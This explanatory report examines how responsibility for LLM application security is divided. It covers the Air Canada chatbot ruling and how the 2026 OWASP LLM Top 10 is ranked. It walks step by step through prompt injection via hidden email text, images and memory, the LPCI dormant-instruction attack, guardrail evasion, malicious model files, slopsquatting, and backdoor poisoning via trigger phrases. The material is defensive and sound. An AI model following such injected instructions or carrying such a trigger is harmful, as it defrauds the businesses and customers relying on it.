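| Who deals with prompt injection? | Four parties, each with its own controls | The customer, with help from the provider's built-in filters | Every type of provider, under one control, while customers check |
| What happens when duties overlap? | One party should be accountable | Whoever performs the task is generally responsible | Several roles can have the same control |

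The deepest disagreement is in the last row. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, describing an earlier edition of the matrix, notes that some controls belong to one role and others are shared, much as in the cloud. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore treats shared responsibility as normal, while CoSAI treats it as the problem to solve.

### Can every component have exactly one owner?

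CoSAI's rule assumes that a system can be divided into separate components. This is true for much of the support assistant. The refund tool and the order lookup, for example, are each a piece of code with a known author. But resistance to prompt injection isn't contained in any single component, because it depends on how the provider trained the model, how the developers assembled the context and what the assistant can access.

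The rule also assumes that each owner can control what it is accountable for. The shop can make its tool refuse refunds above £100 and confirm this with a simple test. A model provider can make successful injections rarer but cannot rule them out. The framework calls for documentation of known weaknesses but sets no acceptable rate, so it doesn't settle whether a provider has failed if one hidden instruction in fifty works. A provider that published that figure could argue that it had done its part.

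The rule of assigning each component to one party also assumes that one owner is better than two. The argument for this is that when two parties are accountable for the same thing, each can expect the other to act. The Coalition for Secure AI says that the rule exists to prevent overlaps, but doesn't apply it throughout. Besides the shared retrieved documents and the shared accountability at L4 and L5, its table of evidence lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

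A serious objection is that if four parties each control part of the defence against prompt injection, dividing it into four components may only change their dispute from who caused the leak to whose component failed. The model provider can still blame the access controls, while the developers blame the model.

CoSAI holds owners responsible for their controls, not for the outcome. After an incident, the task is to identify which controls failed and who must repair each one. If the order lookup returned a stranger's address, the developers must fix the lookup, however badly the model behaved. Several controls can fail at once without conflict, since each owner repairs its own. Single ownership is also compatible with defence in depth, the practice of layering several protections. The provider's filter and the developers' filter can overlap completely, as long as each has one owner.

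Assigning each component to one party works well for repairs, as long as someone can test each control. It is weaker when every control works as its owner promised and the data leaks anyway, because no control has failed and nobody has anything to fix. Someone must also answer for the decision to run the assistant with the risk that remains. The framework partly covers this. Its governance role includes managing risks and keeping a register of them with named owners, and its sample prompts for an AI assistant include one about who has the authority to accept the risk of prompt injection, but it doesn't provide an answer. The deploying organisation is the natural choice, because only it can reduce the assistant's powers or switch it off. In the shop example, adding the remaining risk to the register with the operations director as its owner would make someone accountable for that decision.

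It is unknown whether any of this changes what organisations do. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) promises an end to finger-pointing, faster responses from suppliers and quicker sales, but gives no data for these benefits. The documents from Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance offer no evidence of changed practice either. CoSAI's early measures of success include mapping 100% of an organisation's AI systems to the layers, which would show only that the mapping had been completed. It would be more informative to compare how long organisations take to contain incidents before and after they adopt the framework.

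### The Air Canada ruling

Liability has its own rules, as a dispute over a few hundred dollars at Air Canada shows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, looked for flights on the airline's website. Its chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked at full price and applied within a week. In February 2023, after further emails from Moffatt, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but they could not agree on a refund.

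On 14 February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. This required a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, a customer who reasonably relied on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another.

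The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. It handles small claims of up to $5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners LLP. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the correct total but attributes the ruling to a Canadian court and dates the lawsuit to 2022, when Moffatt was still asking the airline for a refund. The Out-Law News article that CoSAI cites names the tribunal correctly. In its announcement of the framework, CoSAI (2026) also says that the court ordered the airline to honour the discounted fare, but the order was for damages.

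The announcement also attributes the affair to Air Canada's failure to make anyone clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise. The decision contains no finding about that. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it had, and Rivers did not need to know who had built it or supplied any model behind it to order Air Canada to pay, because Moffatt had dealt with the airline.

The framework did not exist in 2024, and a tribunal applying the same test today would not have to follow it. Records of accountability could still help a company defend itself. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. An airline with records of who had checked the chatbot's answers against its fare rules, and when, could have submitted them as evidence. If the furniture shop's assistant wrongly promised a customer a refund, a similar tribunal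 could order the shop to pay, and whether the shop could recover any of the money from the model provider would depend on its contract with the provider.

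## How the OWASP list is made and ranked

The people accountable for the furniture shop's assistant can use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications to learn what can go wrong with it. The list's third edition, published in August 2026, was the first to draw on records of real incidents as well as expert opinion.

### What a Top 10 is for

OWASP has worked on software security for more than 20 years, and its flagship publication is the web Top 10. The "W" in its name used to stand for "Web", and some websites still expand it that way. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates OWASP's generative AI project to May 2023.

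Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that the lists help developers and security teams decide what to work on first. They are awareness documents without legal force, but Respan, a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. A buyer might ask in a questionnaire whether a chatbot "complies with the OWASP Top 10", but the list doesn't define compliance, so a supplier can honestly describe only what it has done about each category.

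The list isn't a complete taxonomy either. A taxonomy should have a place for every case and, ideally, only one. The armchair fraud fits two OWASP categories, prompt injection and excessive agency. Because the list is limited to ten categories, new attacks usually go into existing ones. In 2026, OWASP put instructions hidden in images and audio under prompt injection, and insecure code from AI assistants under improper output handling. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain.

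OWASP has other documents for testing, including an AI Testing Guide. A tester who can only send emails to the shop's assistant can find out whether hidden text triggers a refund, but finding out whether anyone tampered with the model's training data requires access to the systems that built the model. Respan recommends reporting any category the tester can't check as untested, so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

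### Three editions

The table gives the 2026 categories and their ranks in each edition, with a dash where a category did not yet exist.

| 2026 rank | Category | In brief | 2025 rank | 2023 rank | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel | 2 | 6 | None |
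| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs | 6 | 8 | Up 3 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Models, data or software from outside turn out to be unsafe | 3 | 5 | Down 1 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model itself | 4 | 3 | Down 1 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or disrupts the service | 10 | 4 | Up 4 |
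| 7 | Misinformation | False output is credible enough for people or software to act on | 9 | 9 | Up 2 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract the system prompt or other hidden material | 7 | – | Down 1 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the similarity search that selects text for the model | 8 | – | Down 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 2 | Down 5 |

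The 2025 edition, dated 18 November 2024, made the largest changes to the categories. It replaced two entries from 2023 with system prompt leakage and with vector and embedding weaknesses. Model theft became part of unbounded consumption, because an attacker can copy a model's behaviour by sending it enough queries. OWASP divided insecure plugin design between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from.

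Several categories also got broader names in that edition. Model denial of service became unbounded consumption to include runaway costs, and training data poisoning became data and model poisoning because attackers can also strike after training. Overreliance became misinformation, which moved the focus from users who trust a model too much to the false output.

The 2026 edition kept all ten categories and renamed only one. System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, which also covers material such as tool descriptions and retrieved policy text.

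The numbers are ambiguous without a year. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. A security report should therefore include the year, as in LLM06:2026. OWASP's own website also caused confusion for a while. Eric (2026) found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that on 12 August its main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition had been available elsewhere on the site for more than a week.

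Unbounded consumption rose most in the new edition, from tenth to sixth, while excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Accounts of the edition often misstate this. For example, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, which sells security testing software, calls excessive agency the biggest climb on the list. Excessive agency does have the largest rise since 2023, when it was eighth. Unbounded consumption, then called model denial of service, is still two places below its 2023 rank.

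A lower rank doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the category. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, says it fell because everything above it became more urgent. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* says it fell because web developers already know how to fix the problem. Neither cites voting figures that would show which explanation is right.

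### From votes and incidents to a ranking

Earlier editions relied on the judgment of practitioners alone. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project began, and that 2026 was the first time it had enough incident data to influence the ranking. The new method has four steps:

1. Hundreds of practitioners vote on which risks matter most.
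2. The project collects records of things that have gone wrong. For 2026 it gathered 7,714 from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI.
3. Classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, read the records. They found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The other 1,075, about 14%, played no part in the ranking.
4. The project combines the two sources, giving the vote 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%.

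Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads defended the small weight given to incidents by calling the list a consensus product. They said that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. The small weight is reasonable because a new kind of attack has no incident history, and a single large campaign can distort a year's figures.

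Patel points out that the vote measures what practitioners are worried about, and people may worry most about the risks they hear discussed most. Some voters may also have a commercial interest. The project's sponsors include security companies such as F5 and WitnessAI (OWASP, 2026), and it is unclear how many voters work for companies that sell protection against the risks they rank.

The incident count can't measure risk by itself either, because it ignores severity. A £380 refund fraud and the leak of a million customer records each add one to the count. The count also can't be turned into a rate, because the LLM list has no figure for the number of applications in use. The latest web Top 10 draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, so its compilers can calculate what share of them has a given flaw.

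OWASP's announcement and the accounts by Help Net Security, ReversingLabs and Invicti don't give the formula for turning votes and incidents into comparable scores. They also omit the exact number of voters, how OWASP chose them and how accurate the classifiers were. If the classifiers misfiled one record in ten, more than 660 records would be in the wrong category, which could easily change the order of categories with similar counts.

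### A worked example of the weighting

The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10. Category A worries voters but has few recorded incidents, and category B is the reverse. Category C scores low on both. The combined score is

0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score.

| Invented category | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 6.75 + 0.25 = 7.0 |
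| B | 3 | 9 | 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 |

On votes alone, the order would be A, C, B. The incident scores lift B above C but leave it far below A. A category overtakes another only if its incident lead is more than three times its vote deficit. B trails C by 1 point in the vote and leads by 7 in incidents, which is enough. It trails A by 6 points in the vote, so it would need an incident lead of more than 18, and the scale stops at 10. This fits the project leads' description, reported by ReversingLabs, that a quarter of the weight can move an entry by a tier but can't rewrite the list.

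The real formula can't be a simple weighted average of places. Voters put prompt injection first, but by incidents alone it would have been eleventh at best, so OWASP must have compared more than ten candidates. Its weighted average would then be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. According to Infosecurity Magazine, voters and incidents corresponded closely on sensitive information disclosure. If it was second in both, its average of 2.0 would have put it at the top of the list, and even third place in both would have put it ahead of prompt injection.

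So the formula probably accounts for the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote, or OWASP adjusted the incident figures. Without the formula, outsiders can't tell which, or check how firmly prompt injection holds first place.

### Where voters and incidents disagreed

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but had very few recorded incidents. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote and near the top by incidents, and it finished seventh. Respan describes this as the widest disagreement on the list.

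OWASP explains misinformation's seventh-place ranking by saying that false output now causes more damage than voters assume, because other software acts on it. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Invicti thinks seventh place is probably still too low.

The votes and the incident data matched on both excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure, but accounts differ on which matched more closely. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement that the match was clearest for excessive agency. Respan reports that OWASP is most confident in its ranking of sensitive information disclosure.

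The incident data did not cause all the movement. Help Net Security says unbounded consumption rose four places because voters now worry more about exhausted resources and costs. HackerDNA says the new method explains most of the changes since 2025. Checking that would require the 2026 ranking by votes alone, because practitioners' opinions and the method changed at the same time.

### Is there a "defense effect"?

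OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Teams work so hard to stop these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean the defences are working.

Some of this is plausible. Models have become harder to fool, and because the refund tool's code sets a £100 limit, a successful injection may cause a loss too small for anyone to report.

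The explanation is less convincing for the gap as a whole. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incident count. OWASP would have to explain why defence lowers the incident count for one risk and not the other. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, better models can't be the main reason for the low count, and the explanation would have to rest mostly on limits on what applications can do.

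Even an attack that completely defeats the defences can go uncounted. The invented armchair fraud, for example, would probably not reach a vulnerability database, because the shop can repair its own software without a CVE record.

The attack might be recorded in a database of harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database, and Paeth, Atherton and colleagues define its incidents as events that harm individuals and society. The £380 loss might qualify, but someone would have to submit it. MIT, which runs its own classifier on this database, warns that reporting is voluntary and that the reports vary in quality and detail. A shop has little reason to publicise a trick that works on its refund system, and if nobody notices the white text, it may never learn of the attack.

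Even a published report of a prompt injection could end up in another category, because people often know these incidents by their consequences. A report might describe only a chatbot paying a refund it should have refused, which sounds like excessive agency. The accounts of OWASP's method don't specify whether a record could count towards several categories. If each record counted only once, the classifiers may have filed many injections under the resulting harm.

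Misinformation is easier to document because the customer sees the false statement, can take a screenshot and may complain in public. The Air Canada case produced a published ruling that quotes the chatbot. No attacker was involved, so a report of the harm also describes the cause.

The rules for including incidents can greatly change such counts. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, sufficiently detailed findings from security tests, and entries drawn from individual probes in an automated scanner. It excludes cases of bias or unfairness unless they also involve a security problem such as stolen data. These rules favour prompt injection, which researchers often demonstrate. Each entry can have several OWASP categories. The dataset had 7,725 incidents in June 2026, almost the same number as OWASP's collection,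 but this does not show that OWASP used it.

The defence effect and its rivals could all be partly true. They predict different things, though, and data could show how much each contributes.

| Explanation for the low count | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Companies' logs contain many blocked attempts, and poorly defended companies suffer more successful ones |
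| The databases leave out most cases | Prompt injection's share of incidents varies sharply between databases with different admission rules |
| Classifiers sort incidents by their consequences | Human readers find prompt injection behind many incidents in other categories |
| Victims do not notice or report attacks | Investigators find successful attacks in companies' logs that never became public |

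OWASP could test the second and third explanations with the records it already has. It would need to publish the counts for each database separately and have people reread a random sample of the 6,639 records, marking every cause they find. Testing the other two explanations would require data from inside companies.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* collects some of the right information by recording, for each incident involving an AI agent, whether a safeguard existed, whether it held and whether anyone was harmed. But it covers only disclosed events, and companies rarely announce attacks that their filters stopped, so a registry like this can more easily show how defences fail than how often they succeed.

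For now, the low count is weak evidence either way about how serious a risk prompt injection is. Direct tests give a stronger reason to take it seriously, because attackers in those tests still sometimes fool even the most resistant models.

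## Untrusted inputs and components

Four of the ten OWASP categories concern something untrusted getting into an application: prompt injection, supply chain, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses. A single attack can fit two or three of these categories.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Under the 2026 definition, prompt injection occurs when input alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the input can come from a legitimate user as well as an attacker, so an injection can happen by accident. For example, a customer of the furniture shop might forward a courier's email that contains instructions for handling a claim, and the assistant might follow them.

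OWASP divides the category by where the input comes from, according to Respan. In direct injection, it comes from the user or from someone with the user's access. In indirect injection, the model takes in outside material that the user neither wrote nor saw. The invoice email that Barracuda found is an example of indirect injection, and it works like this:

1. The attacker sends a company an invoice with an instruction that the recipient can't see.
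2. An employee has an AI assistant summarise the email.
3. The application puts the whole email into the context, including the hidden part.
4. The model treats the hidden part as an instruction and adds a false priority action to the summary, a change to a supplier's payment details.
5. If the employee trusts the summary, the next payment goes to the attacker.

The attack in this case works even if the assistant has no tools, because the employee does the damage. Restricting the assistant's permissions therefore wouldn't help, but phoning the supplier to confirm the new details would. Some attacks don't require a mistake by an employee. EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, let an attacker extract internal data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking anything.

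The armchair email is harder to classify. The customer who sent it wrote the hidden line and is also the assistant's user, so the injection is direct under OWASP's definition. If the shop's staff used an assistant to summarise complaints, the same email would be an indirect injection, because the staff would be the users. The difference matters when the shop sets permissions. To defend against direct injection, it can limit the model to what that user is already allowed to do. In an indirect injection, the model usually has the victim's permissions, which may be much wider than the attacker's.

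OWASP treats jailbreaking as direct injection that aims to make a model break its safety rules, for example by explaining how to build a weapon. A customer who talks the assistant into a refund outside company policy has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak. Paying refunds is a normal task, and the model provider has no reason to train the model to refuse it, so a model that resists almost every jailbreak may still approve the refund. Other security guidance treats jailbreaking and injection as separate attacks, so a buyer who reads that a product resists "jailbreaks" should ask whether the supplier also tested injection.

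### Images, audio and memory

The 2026 edition extends prompt injection to instructions hidden in images and audio. A model that can read images converts them into numbers that enter the same context as the text. A customer could send the shop a photograph of a broken lamp with instructions in faint lettering on the wall behind it, and a filter that scans only the email's text would miss them. A recording can do the same to an assistant that handles voicemail. Invicti calls this route mostly undefended. Extracting and filtering any visible words in a picture helps, but it may miss patterns that people can't read but that still affect the model.

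Ordinary text can hide instructions too. HackerDNA describes attacks that use invisible Unicode characters, which reach the model but don't appear on a reviewer's screen. Software can and should strip out most of these characters, since text such as a product complaint rarely needs them.

Persistent memory makes a successful injection last longer. Suppose a shop's AI assistant keeps notes about customers so they don't have to repeat themselves. An attacker's email gets the model to save a false note that a customer has pre-approved refunds. The application then loads that note into the context every time the customer writes, even after the email is closed. If the assistant shares notes between customers, one email can affect all of them.

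*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) describes a more elaborate version, in which the attacker stores encoded instructions in a model's memory or a vector database and sets a condition that activates them. The instructions can stay inactive for several sessions before causing an unauthorised action. The paper reports successful tests on platforms including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and concludes that the attack gets past conventional input filters. A filter that examines each message on its own is poorly suited to catching this attack, because the malicious message arrives long before it causes harm. The shop would need to check what the assistant writes to memory, record which message each note came from, and be able to delete every note that came from a hostile message.

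### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that three years ago prompt injection felt like SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now considers that assumption false and says prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes.

Databases have parameterised queries, but OWASP acknowledges in its 2026 entry that prompts have no clean equivalent. Better labelling of text would not be enough, because the shop's assistant would be useless if emails could not affect its choice of action at all. A report of a broken lamp should lead to a refund request, and a question about delivery should lead to a tracking number. A customer's surname, by contrast, should never determine which command a database runs.

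The shop can restore some of the separation by giving up flexibility. It could make customers enter an order number and choose a reason from a menu. Ordinary code would decide whether the claim qualifies, and the model would only write the reply. Hidden text could no longer trigger a refund, although a customer could still choose "arrived broken" for an undamaged lamp.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

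A fixed test sends a defence the same list of attacks each time, but an adaptive attacker finds out what the defence blocks and changes the attack until it gets through. High scores on fixed tests are therefore a poor guide to how a defence will perform against a motivated attacker.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes two studies of guardrails. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), attackers disguised their text with invisible characters, look-alike letters and small changes computed to mislead the detector. They evaded widely used guardrails up to 100% of the time, so some products could not stop a disguised attack at all, though not every guardrail always fails. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* found that a guardrail's performance varies drastically with the style of attack, and that simple detectors sometimes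 matched or beat the most advanced ones on unfamiliar attacks.

Training the model itself has worked better, as the 2.0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 showed. If each round of fifteen attempts had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker's chance after *n* rounds would be

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which passes one half at 35 rounds, or 525 emails. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from failure, which improves their chances, but a model that has resisted one trick will probably resist similar ones, which reduces them. The calculation mainly shows why a shop that lets strangers send unlimited emails shouldn't treat 2% as its overall risk. Limiting how many claims one customer can make is a cheap way to keep the number of attempts down.

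Srivastava and colleagues also caution that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible, and that the rate depends on whether the attacks suit the application. A bank's chatbot needs to be tested with attacks about banking. The shop would learn little from a supplier's average success rate for general-purpose attacks, and more from testing its own refund rules repeatedly.

The shop can't make its filter as strict as possible, because most of its email is legitimate. Suppose it receives 10,000 emails a month, of which 10 are hostile, and a filter catches 95% of the hostile ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter would block about 100 legitimate emails and 9 or 10 hostile ones, so only about one blocked email in twelve would be an attack. Staff who get used to releasing legitimate emails may release the armchair email too.

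Other detectors have similar limits. A canary is a marker in the prompt that triggers an alarm if it appears in the output, and a watchdog model checks another model's work. NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* calls both interesting extra layers but "inherently insufficient for primary defense mechanisms". A canary catches only attacks that copy the marker, and an attacker can try to fool the watchdog as well as the model it checks.

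OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to enforce limits outside it. As Dave Hayes of the identity software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs, permissions can be deterministic even though a model is probabilistic.

| Mitigation | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A more resistant model | Make successful injections rare | Guarantee that none succeed |
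| Input filters and watchdog models | Stop known attacks and raise alarms | Reliably stop an attacker who adapts |
| Limits in the tool's code | Cap each loss, however badly the model behaves | Stop frauds below the cap |
| Approval by staff | Catch actions that look wrong to a person | Work when reviewers are rushed or misled by a false summary |

HackerDNA reports that the 2026 edition also includes a check called the "lethal trifecta", from the software developer Simon Willison. An agent is in danger if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The furniture shop's assistant does all three. It has to read strangers' emails and reply to them, so the shop can reduce the danger only by limiting the assistant's access to private data.

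HackerDNA claims that removing any one of the three prevents high-impact attacks. That is a good rule for data theft but too broad for fraud. The armchair email needs only untrusted content and a tool that pays out, so an assistant without access to anyone's private data could still lose the £380.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts the principle of containment but worries that companies will respond by adding ever more gates and approval steps. An agent generates new behaviour each time it runs, so nobody can approve it all beforehand. He would rather companies detect failures quickly, find their causes and adapt. For refunds, the shop needs both containment and monitoring. Monitoring would show that hidden text caused Tuesday's payment and help prevent the next one, but only after the shop had lost the £380.

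### Supply chain

The supply chain category covers unsafe things that an organisation gets from others. In an article produced with OWASP, SC Media lists third-party models, training data, adapters and model files alongside conventional software. An adapter is a small file that changes how a larger model behaves, and developers often share adapters publicly. Respan adds the services that merge models or convert them between formats, where an attacker can tamper with a model without touching the customer's code. The 2026 edition also covers model files that are not what they are presented as.

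The simplest attack does not involve the model's answers at all:

1. An attacker uploads a model to a public repository under a convincing name.
2. A developer downloads it. The file uses pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as data.
3. The developer's program loads the file, and the commands run with the program's permissions.
4. The attacker can now read files or steal passwords, even if nobody ever asks the model a question.

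Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the repository at the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. Developers often take popularity as a sign that others have checked a model, so the ranking would have helped the malware spread.

AI coding assistants have added another route for malicious code because they sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. In slopsquatting, attackers work out which names an assistant is likely to invent and publish malicious packages under those names. A developer who then follows the recommendation installs the attacker's package. Checking that the package exists does not protect the developer, because the attacker has already published it.

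File hashes and digital signatures can show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest or that nobody tampered with the model before it was signed. A model card is weaker evidence because it only describes where a model came from. Safer file formats remove the easiest way for an attacker to run commands when a model loads, but OWASP warns that an attacker can still hide a backdoor in the computational graph of an ONNX file, which sets out the model's calculations. It is therefore sensible to load an unfamiliar model first on an isolated machine with no passwords and no network connection. This limits the damage from malware, but it won't catch a model whose only fault is that it gives harmful answers.

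The furniture shop doesn't download its model, so it depends on the provider for most of these checks. It still has to check the software packages that connect the model to the refund tool.

### Data and model poisoning

In data and model poisoning, an attacker corrupts data or a model to build in harmful behaviour. The 2026 category covers every point at which an application takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, including original training, fine-tuning, embedding creation, retrieval and the distribution of finished models. It also covers attackers who use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour or install a hidden trigger.

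If the furniture shop fine-tunes its model on old support emails and the staff's replies, anyone who has written to the shop will have contributed to its training data.

1. Over several months, an attacker's accounts send in genuine complaints about broken goods. Each contains the same unusual phrase, and staff approve the refunds.
2. The shop fine-tunes the model on these exchanges, and the model learns to associate the phrase with approval.
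3. The shop tests the new model on ordinary complaints. It behaves normally, because none of them contains the phrase.
4. The attacker adds the phrase to a false claim.

An attacker may need to corrupt only a small share of a model's training data. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study cited by Vectra AI, researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is still 10 million tokens. The study was an experiment, so it shows that such an attack can work but doesn't measure how often anyone tries it. Vectra AI found no figure for that in the surveys and analysts' reports it checked.

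OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a separate guide, recommends tracking who has handled the data, making the training process reproducible and checking the training data for statistical anomalies. These measures work best against large or clumsy changes. The attacker in the shop example sends genuine complaints, and a few dozen of them among many thousands may not stand out. OWASP also recommends adversarial testing before deployment, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never try it. Vectra AI argues that a security team has most influence over who can write to the data. The shop can't fully control who emails it, but it can limit how many training examples come from any one customer.

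A poisoned model is expensive to repair. HackerDNA points out that it can't be patched, so the organisation has to recheck the data and retrain the model, or replace it. A poisoned document in a retrieval store is much easier to deal with because the organisation can delete it, though any replies, notes or copies based on it also need checking.

### Vector and embedding weaknesses

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a piece of text. A separate model produces the embeddings, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. This lets an application find a passage about "damaged goods" for a customer who wrote "my lamp arrived in pieces", although the two have no words in common. A vector database stores the vectors for all the documents.

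Applications often compare two vectors **a** and **b** by their cosine similarity,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the vectors' lengths. The answer is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. Every vector below has length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is also 1. The customer's message has the vector (0.8, 0.6).

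| Document | Vector | Similarity to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on damaged goods | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Lamp assembly guide | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| Staff holiday rota | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

If the application retrieves the two closest documents, the model reads the policy and the assembly guide. The formula does not check whether the documents are true or whether this customer may see them. The 2026 category covers attacks on this layer, including attacks on memory systems and caches that use the same kind of search.

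One customer's data can reach another when several organisations share a vector database. Suppose the furniture shop and a rival use the same helpdesk supplier:

1. The supplier stores both companies' documents in one index.
2. An employee of the rival asks the helpdesk about discounts on armchairs.
3. The search compares the question with everything in the index, and the closest match is the furniture shop's confidential price list.
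4. If the application doesn't check who owns the document, the price list enters the context and the model quotes from it.

Checking ownership after the search stops the model from reading the list but can still leak information. If the application retrieves the five closest documents, removes two that belong to other companies and shows three, the employee can infer that someone else has documents on the subject and can learn more about them by varying the question. HackerDNA warns that similarity scores and response times can give similar clues. Singh and colleagues match this category to two CWE weaknesses that concern such observable differences, one of them specific to timing.

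The vectors themselves can also leak information. In an embedding inversion attack, someone who obtains a vector reconstructs much of the text it encodes. Singh and colleagues describe an attacker who intercepts a search and recovers personal data from the vector alone. A company should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the documents they came from.

Open WebUI, a platform that organisations can run on their own computers, recently had an access flaw of this kind. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54019 Open WebUI*, users of versions before 0.9.6 could bypass the permission checks on each document collection. This happened when the platform ran on the vector database Milvus in multitenancy mode, which is meant for storing several parties' data together. The checks let through certain collection names that they did not recognise, when it would have been safer to refuse every unknown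 name.

Milvus had a more serious flaw, described in Vulners' *CVE-2025-64513*, through which an attacker without an account could bypass all authentication and gain full administrative access. Versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 fix it. HackerDNA rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and reports that OWASP cites it in this category. But it is an ordinary login failure that an attacker could exploit without knowing anything about embeddings. Security teams that already know how to manage database access can deal with much of this category.

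The most reliable protection for the shared helpdesk is a separate index for each company, which costs more to run but keeps one company's searches from returning another's documents. Filtering by permission before the search is cheaper, but it works only if the filter covers every route to the data and someone updates it when employees change jobs. Neither measure stops an authorized person from adding a false document.

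### A false document in the retrieval store

Suppose a lamp supplier who can edit the shop's product documents adds a page with false refund information. The threat's category depends on how the page works.

| The planted page | Closest category | Support in OWASP's text |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a hidden instruction, which the model follows | Indirect prompt injection | Strong, since the definition includes retrieved content |
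| States a false refund policy but gives no instruction | Data and model poisoning | Partial, since that category includes retrieval but the definition of prompt injection may fit too |
| Has wording that makes the search choose it for almost any complaint | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Strong for the manipulation of the search, while the false content is still poisoning |

OWASP separates prompt injection from vector weaknesses by what an attack exploits. As Respan explains it, injection exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions, while attacks on vector weaknesses exploit the embedding space and the similarity search. Under that rule, the dormant instructions described in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection* are prompt injection even when they are stored in a vector database. OWASP's separate list for agents gives memory its own category.

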